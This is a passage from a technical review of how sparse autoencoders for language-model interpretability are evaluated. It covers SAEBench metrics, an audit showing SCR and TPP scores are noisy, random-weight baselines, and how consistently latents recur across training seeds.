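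The best version used Gemma 3 27B, trained on 48,000 examples from Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their descriptions. For latents not seen in training, a judge model rated the new descriptions as agreeing with the existing ones in 52.3% of cases on one test set and 56.1% on another with stricter quality checks. Agreement was 80.5% on a third set, made up of latents from the early part of a Matryoshka SAE. Without training, the same model scored less than 3%. Agreement was much lower for latents from late layers.

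The decoder direction clearly carries information about what activates a latent. But as Meng and colleagues say, agreement with the existing descriptions doesn't show that the new ones are accurate, because the existing descriptions come from the ordinary pipeline and share its faults. If that pipeline labels a "coff" latent "references to coffee", the trained model gets credit for repeating the mistake. Some disagreements may be improvements. For a latent whose most active token was always "forever", the existing description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new one was "forever".

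### What a high score establishes

A high detection score is good evidence that the description separates the active texts in the test from the inactive ones, but weaker evidence about the latent in general, because another sample of texts can give a different score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scoring of about 250 latents in each of two models with new random samples from the same collection of text. Lasting differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other, and for essentially none of the variation in simulation scores. The ten best latents in one sample were no more likely than chance to be among the ten best in the next.

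Average scores varied much less than the scores of single latents. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score in the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Researchers can therefore trust the average for a whole SAE more than the score of a single latent, and should retest any latent that an explanation or audit depends on.

A latent can score well on new texts without reflecting anything the model has learned. McCann cites work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights scored about as well as SAEs trained on real language models. A latent can closely follow a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use.

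## Benchmark suites and the reliability of their scores

Until 2025, most researchers who proposed a new SAE design evaluated it by its reconstruction at a given L0 and a few tests of their own choosing, so their results were hard to compare. SAEBench is a shared set of eight tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs for it, covering seven designs, dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0 targets from 20 to 640. They trained each SAE on activations from one middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order so that differences in score would come from the SAEs themselves.

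Two of the eight metrics are loss recovered and an automatic description score. A third extends the first-letter test for absorption to every layer. A fourth, unlearning, forces chosen latents to negative values and checks whether the model gets worse at questions about dangerous biology while still answering unrelated ones. The other four are k-sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and RAVEL. These four test whether known concepts have their own latents, and many claims that one design beats another are based on them.

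### k-sparse probing

The sparse probing test measures how well a probe can detect a concept using only $k$ latents. Suppose the concept is "nurse" and the texts are short biographies, half of them about nurses. The test averages each latent's value over the tokens of each biography. Latent A averages 0.9 on the biographies of nurses and 0.1 on the others, while latent B averages 1.5 and 1.2. The test picks A over B because the gap between A's averages is larger.

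With $k=1$, the probe is a cut-off on latent A. If A exceeds the cut-off on 400 of 500 new biographies of nurses and on 50 of 500 others, the accuracy is $(400+450)/1000=85\%$. Suppose many of the missed nurses are school nurses, for whom the SAE has a separate latent. With $k=2$, the probe can also use that latent. If it then identifies 60 more nurses without any new false positives, accuracy rises to 91%. A low score at $k=1$ that improves quickly with $k$ is therefore a sign that the SAE has split the concept across several latents.

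SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. All the SAEs clearly beat probes on the same number of raw residual stream coordinates, but the SAEs' scores were so close that the test did little to distinguish them from one another.

### Removing a concept: SCR and TPP

SCR and TPP set latents to zero and measure the effect on a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues consider this a stricter test than steering, because a few latents may be enough to change a model's behaviour, whereas removing a concept requires finding all the latents that represent it. SCR automates the SHIFT method, in which a person chooses the latents to remove. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues developed SCR and TPP before SAEBench.

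SCR begins with a deliberately biased classifier. It learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender as well as profession. The test finds the $N$ latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe, sets them to zero, and tries the classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

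where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If removing ten latents raises accuracy from 65% to 75%, and the best possible is 90%, the SCR at top-10 is $0.10/0.25=0.4$.

TPP, which doesn't need a biased dataset, trains one probe per class, for example one for each of five professions, and then sets to zero the $N$ latents that matter most for one class. That class's contribution to the score is the drop in its probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the other probes by 2, the contribution is 0.18.

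### RAVEL

RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity and leave other facts alone. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The test encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, learns which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. The *cause* score measures how often the intended answer changes, and the *isolation* score measures how often the other answers stay the same. The headline score, *disentanglement*, is the average of the two. A supervised method that was not restricted to an SAE's latents reached 0.87.

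### Better reconstruction, mixed task scores

In the main comparison, which used SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably predict better task scores. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best of the seven designs and Matryoshka came fifth. But at an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka was best or nearly best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. Hierarchical SAEs led by 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than P-anneal SAEs but scored worse on absorption.

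Wider dictionaries improved reconstruction and automatic description scores, while absorption and SCR got worse for most designs. Matryoshka SAEs mostly kept or improved their scores as they grew, but their advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and they did not lead on SCR on Pythia-160M. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the advantage may also shrink or vanish in smaller dictionaries, and the designs built mainly to improve reconstruction were often hard to tell apart.

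In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) also found that reconstruction and task scores can move in opposite directions. They rescaled activations before training so that every direction had the same variance. For TopK SAEs, explained variance fell from 0.837 to 0.794, but the accuracy of one-latent probes rose from 0.754 to 0.809.

Task scores can be misleading too. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their training, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all. The researchers think the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents.

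### One SAE, five seeds

In May 2026 Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of six of its evaluations: SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automatic descriptions, the original sparse probing, and a newer version called sae-probes. Sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the strength of the probe's L1 penalty by cross-validation, testing several strengths on held-out parts of the training data.

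The simplest check was to score the same SAE five times with different seeds. Since the SAE never changed, any difference between the scores was noise from the evaluation. The table gives results for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. "Top-50" means the test zeroed 50 latents.

| Metric | Standard deviation | Mean score | Deviation as share of mean | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
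| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.001 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.019 | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
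| SCR top-500 | 0.022 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |

The last column answers a practical question: if someone scores two SAEs once each, how far apart must the scores be before the gap is unlikely to be noise? If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$. Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, so the 95% threshold uses the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives a multiplier of 2.78:

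$$|\Delta|^*=2.78\times s\sqrt2\approx3.93\,s$$

If an old design scores 0.09 on TPP top-50 and a new one scores 0.15, a paper could report a 67% improvement. But the gap of 0.06 is below the threshold of 0.083, so it could easily be noise. On sae-probes with $k=5$, a gap of only 0.01 would be enough to indicate a real difference.

Averaging over several seeds lowers the threshold. With three seeds per SAE, Chanin's formula gives about $2.3s$, or 0.048 for TPP top-50, so a gap of 0.06 between averages would exceed the threshold. With five seeds it gives about $1.5s$. The audit lists these multipliers as 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from its formula. The thresholds are approximate because the noise varied by up to a factor of two between SAEs. They also leave out the effect of retraining the same design with a new seed.

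In the RAVEL rows, disentanglement is far less noisy than the cause score, although it is the average of cause and isolation. If the errors in those two scores were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013 instead of 0.001, so the errors must largely cancel. A likely reason is that copying more latents in one run changes more of the intended answers and also more of the answers that should stay the same.

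### Scores during training

A measure of quality should normally improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and ran the tests at 28 points during training. Scores for reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automatic descriptions and RAVEL disentanglement improved. TPP improved when the test removed ten latents or fewer, but both TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more. SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs when the test removed ten latents, its usual setting. The steeper of these two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the measured period.

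Chanin treats these declines as clear evidence against the metrics. The declines might partly reflect a real change, because Karvonen and colleagues noted that absorption increases with training time, and an absorbed concept is harder to remove with a fixed number of latents. This could explain a decline at top-10, but it is a poor explanation at top-500, where the test removes so many latents that spreading a concept across a few more should matter little.

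### Close variants of one design

Most papers compare SAEs that are much more alike than BatchTopK and Matryoshka. For a harder test, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used. Chanin trained each variant three times with different seeds, then divided the variation in each score into three parts: differences between variants, differences between seeds, and fluctuations during a run.

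There were 34 scores, counting each setting of a metric separately. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of them. Noise alone would produce a share that large less than once in a thousand trials. Chanin classes four of the seven as reconstruction metrics, although one of these measures the fraction of latents that are alive. The other three were sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$ and RAVEL disentanglement. Another twelve scores showed weak evidence of a difference between variants, and fifteen showed none.

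On SCR top-10 and TPP top-10, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds. A researcher who had trained each variant once would have chosen among them largely by chance. Three different winners is weak evidence by itself, since picking at random from four variants would give that result about 38% of the time.

The low count doesn't prove that 27 of the scores are bad, because the variants may have been so close in quality that even a perfect metric would not separate them. But for someone using these tests to choose between similar SAEs, the choice of metric would have determined which one ranked best. Across the informative metrics, the average rank correlation was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and only 0.08 for the close variants.

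### Comparison with known quality

Repeatable scores can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations of SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and adapted sparse probing, SCR and TPP to this synthetic data. A typical probing task was to detect whether one feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", was active. The check could not cover automatic descriptions or RAVEL, which require real language.

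Sparse probing did well. With 16 latents, its scores had a rank correlation with the accuracy of the SAE's directions (MCC) of 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations. However, with the same number of latents, almost every SAE scored near the ceiling on single features (above 0.99), although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP top-10 had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC. Strangely, the correlation was 0.42 when the test used features too rare to expect the SAEs to learn them. TPP may therefore depend on how features mix rather than on whether the SAE has found them.

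SCR scores had a correlation of 0.65 with SAE quality when the test deleted 10 latents (top-10), as high as some of the sparse probing results. At top-500 the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. One possible explanation is that a good SAE stores the unwanted concept in a few latents, so the test also deletes hundreds of useful ones. Even at top-10, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an ideal SAE made of the true features. On three variations of the synthetic data, the top-10 correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but these figures are rough because each variation had only five trained SAEs.

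### What the audit means for published comparisons

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is stronger because at small $N$ it is mostly noise and at large $N$ it falls with training. SCR at top-10 has some value in the synthetic tests, but nobody knows which version of the synthetic data is closest to a language model, so it is unclear how much to trust the metric. More seeds would reduce the noise in either metric but would not solve this problem.

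Much of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs does not depend on SCR or TPP. They have lower absorption, score well on sparse probing and RAVEL, and rank first on SynthSAEBench. Their 30% lead on an SCR of about 0.3 is a difference of 0.09, well above the noise threshold of 0.031 at top-10. The difference in score is real, but it may not mean the latents are better. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) also relied partly on concept-removal tests to argue for the design.

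Other claims depend more on the doubtful metrics. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) added a penalty for similar decoder directions and reported a 6% gain on SCR, with results on par with other SAEs on the other SAEBench tasks. If that is 6% of a score near 0.3, the gap is about 0.02, which is too small to trust from one seed per SAE. The paper compared SAEs at eight levels of L0, and a gain at every level would be more convincing. Its other main result, 65% less absorption, does not depend on SCR.

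For ReLU SAEs, Sarawatula and Klindt reported that whitening raised TPP by 372%. The percentage is large because the score started low, rising from 0.021 to 0.098. These scores are averages over many SAEs, so the single-seed threshold doesn't apply. However, neither TPP nor SCR changed significantly for TopK SAEs. The gain in sparse probing, about 0.055 for both designs, is more believable.

SCR remains in use. *Aligned Training* (2026) relies on it to show that a new training method gives more useful latents, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites SCR and TPP alongside sparse probing. Three months after the audit, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still stated that a higher SCR score means a better SAE.

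Chanin advises reporting the reconstruction metrics, both forms of sparse probing, automatic descriptions and RAVEL disentanglement, and considers sae-probes the most reliable task metric. Chanin also shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but added the wrong vector. Scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automatic descriptions did not change beyond noise, because they use only the encoder, while SCR, TPP and RAVEL scores collapsed. Since the recommendations leave out SCR and TPP, RAVEL is the only recommended task metric that would catch a bad decoder. However, SAEBench's version of RAVEL has datasets only for Gemma-2-2B, and nobody has checked it against known features.

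Even the reliable scores are averages, and most give every sampled latent the same weight. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that latents which supply more of the SAE's total activity should count for more. Across the SAEs they studied, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activity on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. The dominant latents were less interpretable and more redundant, so an SAE can get a good average score even when the latents that appear most often in explanations are among its worst.

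## Random controls and repeated training runs

A detection score of 0.90 means little unless we know what latents that had learned nothing would score. To find out, researchers have kept part of an SAE random while training the rest, and have trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. Several standard scores stayed surprisingly high in both cases. Researchers also train the same SAE several times from different seeds to see which latents recur.

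### SAEs with random parts

Besides their synthetic tests, Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE on real models in which the latents' encoder or decoder directions stayed random or nearly so:

- With a *frozen decoder*, every latent keeps a random decoder direction, and only the encoder learns.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the encoder directions stay random, so chance largely decides which texts activate a latent. Training sets only its threshold and its decoder direction.
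- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the decoder directions start out random and can move a little. After each training step, the program pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has fallen below 0.8.

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE still had most of its decoder directions close to their random starting points, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

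Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on three measures, but the three scores do not all come from the same baseline. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on interpretability (0.88 in one passage), against 0.90 for the trained SAE, and 0.73 on causal editing, measured with RAVEL, against 0.72. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE. The scores in the table are averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

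| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every task. The frozen decoder came close on probing but did badly on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because none of the intended answers would change and all the others would stay the same. The frozen decoder's score was above 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE's.

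The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its latents can move far enough from their random starting directions to align partly with real features. If a latent starts at a random direction $r$, and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, the latent is allowed to move to $0.8r+0.6f$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The closest of 74,000 purely random directions in this space would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that this SAE must succeed by combining nearly random directions, because they calculated that a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction. That calculation doesn't rule out partial alignment. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68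 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

The frozen encoder is the most suitable control for probing and interpretability because both measures use only the encoder, as Chanin's test with shuffled decoder directions showed. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder. The frozen encoder did clearly worse than the trained SAE, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability and a probing accuracy of 0.64. Guessing gives 0.5, however, so the frozen encoder still achieved more than 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since a few of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the best one.

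They repeated the comparison on a later layer, on Llama-3-8B and with JumpReLU SAEs, which gave 30 comparisons for each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. The editing results from the later layer and from Llama are especially weak evidence, because even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, barely better than an edit that does nothing.

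"Match" is therefore too strong a word for these results, but they do show that anyone who reports a probing accuracy of 0.72 should also report the accuracy of a partly random SAE. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new design, using several seeds, and examining the gap on each measure separately. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

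### Language models with random weights

The frozen baselines remove learning from the SAE but still use a trained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. One version used the model's weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either with or without keeping the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model). As a control that should fail, they also used the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding for every occurrence of a token, even when the token was repeated.

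For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions by fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance also distinguished the control from the rest more clearly than it distinguished the trained model from the random versions. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding for a one-layer transformer.

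How can a network that has learned nothing give interpretable latents? Part of the answer may be that text is already sparse, since any particular word is absent from most positions. Suppose the input to a layer is $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions for words and $z$ says which are present. If the layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx=(WD)\,z$$

Changing the directions leaves $z$ the same, so an SAE can still find a latent for each word. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions. In toy experiments, a random MLP kept this sparse structure and may have strengthened it, but Heap and colleagues do not determine how much each effect contributes in a transformer.

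The latents' activity supports this explanation. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. A latent that is active only on "stop" has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, so their latents mostly responded to one token or a few. Such latents are easy to describe, which helps to explain their good scores.

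The result therefore does not mean that SAEs find the same things in trained and random models, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim this. They also cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained transformer than from a random one. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter concluded from replies by several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, that the results were valid but partly due to the automatic description pipeline.

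Both kinds of control show that if a score stays high after the learning is removed, a high score is poor evidence of learning. This doesn't mean that nothing was learned, just as two people with the same mark on an easy test may know different things. Researchers need a measure that falls when the learning is removed, and agreement between seeds is one such measure.

### Matching latents across seeds

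When researchers train an SAE twice from different random starting weights, the same latent can end up as number 17 in one run and number 9,240 in the other. To compare the runs, they have to pair up latents by direction. They can match each latent in the first SAE to the latent in the second with the highest cosine similarity, but then two latents can have the same partner. Alternatively, they can use the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, as in SynthSAEBench.

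Suppose latents A1 and A2 in the first run have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1 in the second, and of 0.2 and 0.3 with B2. The first method finds that both have a close match in B1. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 paired with B2 at a similarity of only 0.3. The choice of method rarely matters in practice, because most latents have the same partner under both.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied the one-to-one method separately to encoder directions and decoder directions. They called a latent *shared* if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, a test that random directions would almost never pass. They called the other latents *orphans*.

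Their main experiment used TopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on the activations of an MLP in Pythia-160M over 8 billion tokens. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights, yet two of them shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were compared. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

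Some orphans had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose selected such examples to show that orphans can be interpretable, and latents that recurred in more SAEs had higher scores on average. But an auditor who relies on a single SAE could miss an interpretable latent that appears in an SAE trained with another seed.

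The overlap fell as SAEs got wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. Absorption probably isn't the main cause of the differences between runs, since absorption gets worse with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features a model uses.

Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers using these SAEs, and the shared starting weights may have made the matches look better than they would have with different seeds.

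### Latents that nearly always recur

A comparison of two runs can't distinguish a latent that recurs half the time from one that always does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent *stable* if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and *unstable* if it recurred in at most 5%. (Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, use "stability" for something different, namely whether the latents within one dictionary can be told apart.)

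About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The other 38% were spread widely in between. On average, a latent recurred in about three quarters of the other runs.

Removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They chose this ratio to make the comparison fair, because stable latents were active about two and a half times as often.

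The descriptions of stable and unstable latents also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

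Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of similarity cut-offs. Descriptions of the random model's latents could still get high detection scores, so stability reveals a difference between the trained and random models that automatic descriptions miss. The control used only one small model, so larger models might behave differently.

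Designs differ a good deal in how stable they are. These are the results for the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but explained the least variance. The JumpReLU SAE explained as much variance as the best TopK SAE and was more stable. For TopK SAEs, a higher L0 lowered stability, but SAEs with more active latents do better on tests of absorption and sensitivity.

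Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, even when they controlled for sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were more consistent than ReLU ones on Pythia-160M. They tuned each design to be as consistent as possible, and many latents in their ReLU SAEs were rarely active, which lowered those SAEs' average consistency. Which design is most consistent probably depends on how researchers choose each design's settings and whether they count rarely active latents.

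All three studies found that common latents generally recur more than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. Peng and colleagues' theory also predicts this pattern, because it guarantees recovery of the most common atoms first.

### Two sets of axes for one plane

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many equally good ways to describe something that every SAE captures, as with the circle of weekdays. The triangle of directions used earlier shows how two such descriptions can fail to match. Suppose part of a model's activations varies freely over a plane, with no direction more common than another. One SAE covers this plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another SAE, trained with a different seed, has latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.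 Both can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly with at most two active latents.

Take the point $(1,0)$. The first SAE needs one latent, the one at 0 degrees. The second SAE needs two, at 60 and 300 degrees:

$$\left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)+\left(\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)=(1,0)$$

For the point $(-1,0)$ the reverse is true, so neither SAE is better overall. But each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of only 0.5. By the usual cut-off of 0.7, the two SAEs share no latents, although they describe the same plane perfectly well.

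To test whether this could explain their results, Gerasimov and colleagues made synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds all recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although they covered a similar region with each seed.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupied a region with fewer dimensions than the stable ones did, and the main directions of this region were nearly the same in every run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one SAE worked about as well on another. Unstable latents are therefore not simply noise. But by the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, the region fills about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and two regions that large would overlap a good deal by chance. As Gerasimov and colleagues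 acknowledge, the evidence shows that different choices of axes can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it.

### More training data

In the main GPT-2 setting, the share of unstable latents fell at first with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. This suggests that too little data was not the only cause of the disagreement.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied smaller amounts of data. In October 2026 they reported how SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens compare with one trained on 500 million. They used the same test for shared latents as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

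| Training tokens | BatchTopK, shared with the 500-million-token SAE | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The loss recovered by the reconstructions was already close to its final level at 25 million tokens, and one-latent probing results changed little. Scores for automatic descriptions went up in some settings and down in others. A researcher who watched only these measures would conclude that training was finished even though the latents were still changing.

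Early in training, latents were often becoming more similar to identifiable partners in the other run. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, though very few were similar enough to count as shared. Partners can have different meanings. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the description from the smaller run mentioned medical topics such as cancer, while the larger run's mentioned mathematical expressions and code.

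These runs used different amounts of data, so the table does not measure agreement between seeds. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If the SAEs started from the same weights, runs with independent seeds would probably agree less than the runs in the table.

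Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs converge to the same latents as the amount of training data grows, if there is only one best dictionary and training finds it. The plane example does not meet the first condition, because many dictionaries are equally good there.

### Attempts to make latents more stable

One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench. An SAE built from the latents that recurred least did much worse. An SAE can therefore be both stable and good at reconstruction, but producing one this way requires training several. Some of the chosen latents also became less stable during the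 final training, which suggests that directions specific to one run help with reconstruction.

Another remedy is to penalize the squared size of the SAE's weights during training. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), this penalty raised the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds from less than 2% to about 35% for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M.

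However, the penalty left about 90% of the latents dead. With 40 active latents per token, 1,699 of 16,384 remained. The number of shared latents therefore rose from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with 1,700 latents to test this.

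They also report that steering with the surviving latents worked in 13.0% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for latents from the ordinary SAE. These rates count only latents with a valid description. All 300 sampled latents from the ordinary SAE had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE did. If the other 115 count as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate falls to 8.0%, and most of the improvement disappears.

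Other researchers have trained several SAEs side by side with a penalty for disagreeing. Song and colleagues object that this forces agreement without removing the cause of the disagreement. The SAEs could agree because of the penalty, which would make their agreement weaker evidence about the language model.

### The case for a consistency standard

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction, and Barez and colleagues give similar advice. If another seed gives different latents, nobody can replicate a finding about a particular latent, and researchers have to label the new latents from scratch. Consistency matters even more when a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the latents and their descriptions, because outsiders cannot check them against that data.

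They propose measuring consistency with the mean correlation coefficient that SynthSAEBench uses, with a second learned dictionary in place of the true features. Their best TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M scored 0.80. Latents that matched well also tended to have similar descriptions. For pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, a language model rated how similar their descriptions were at 8.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.7 for the worst-matched pairs.

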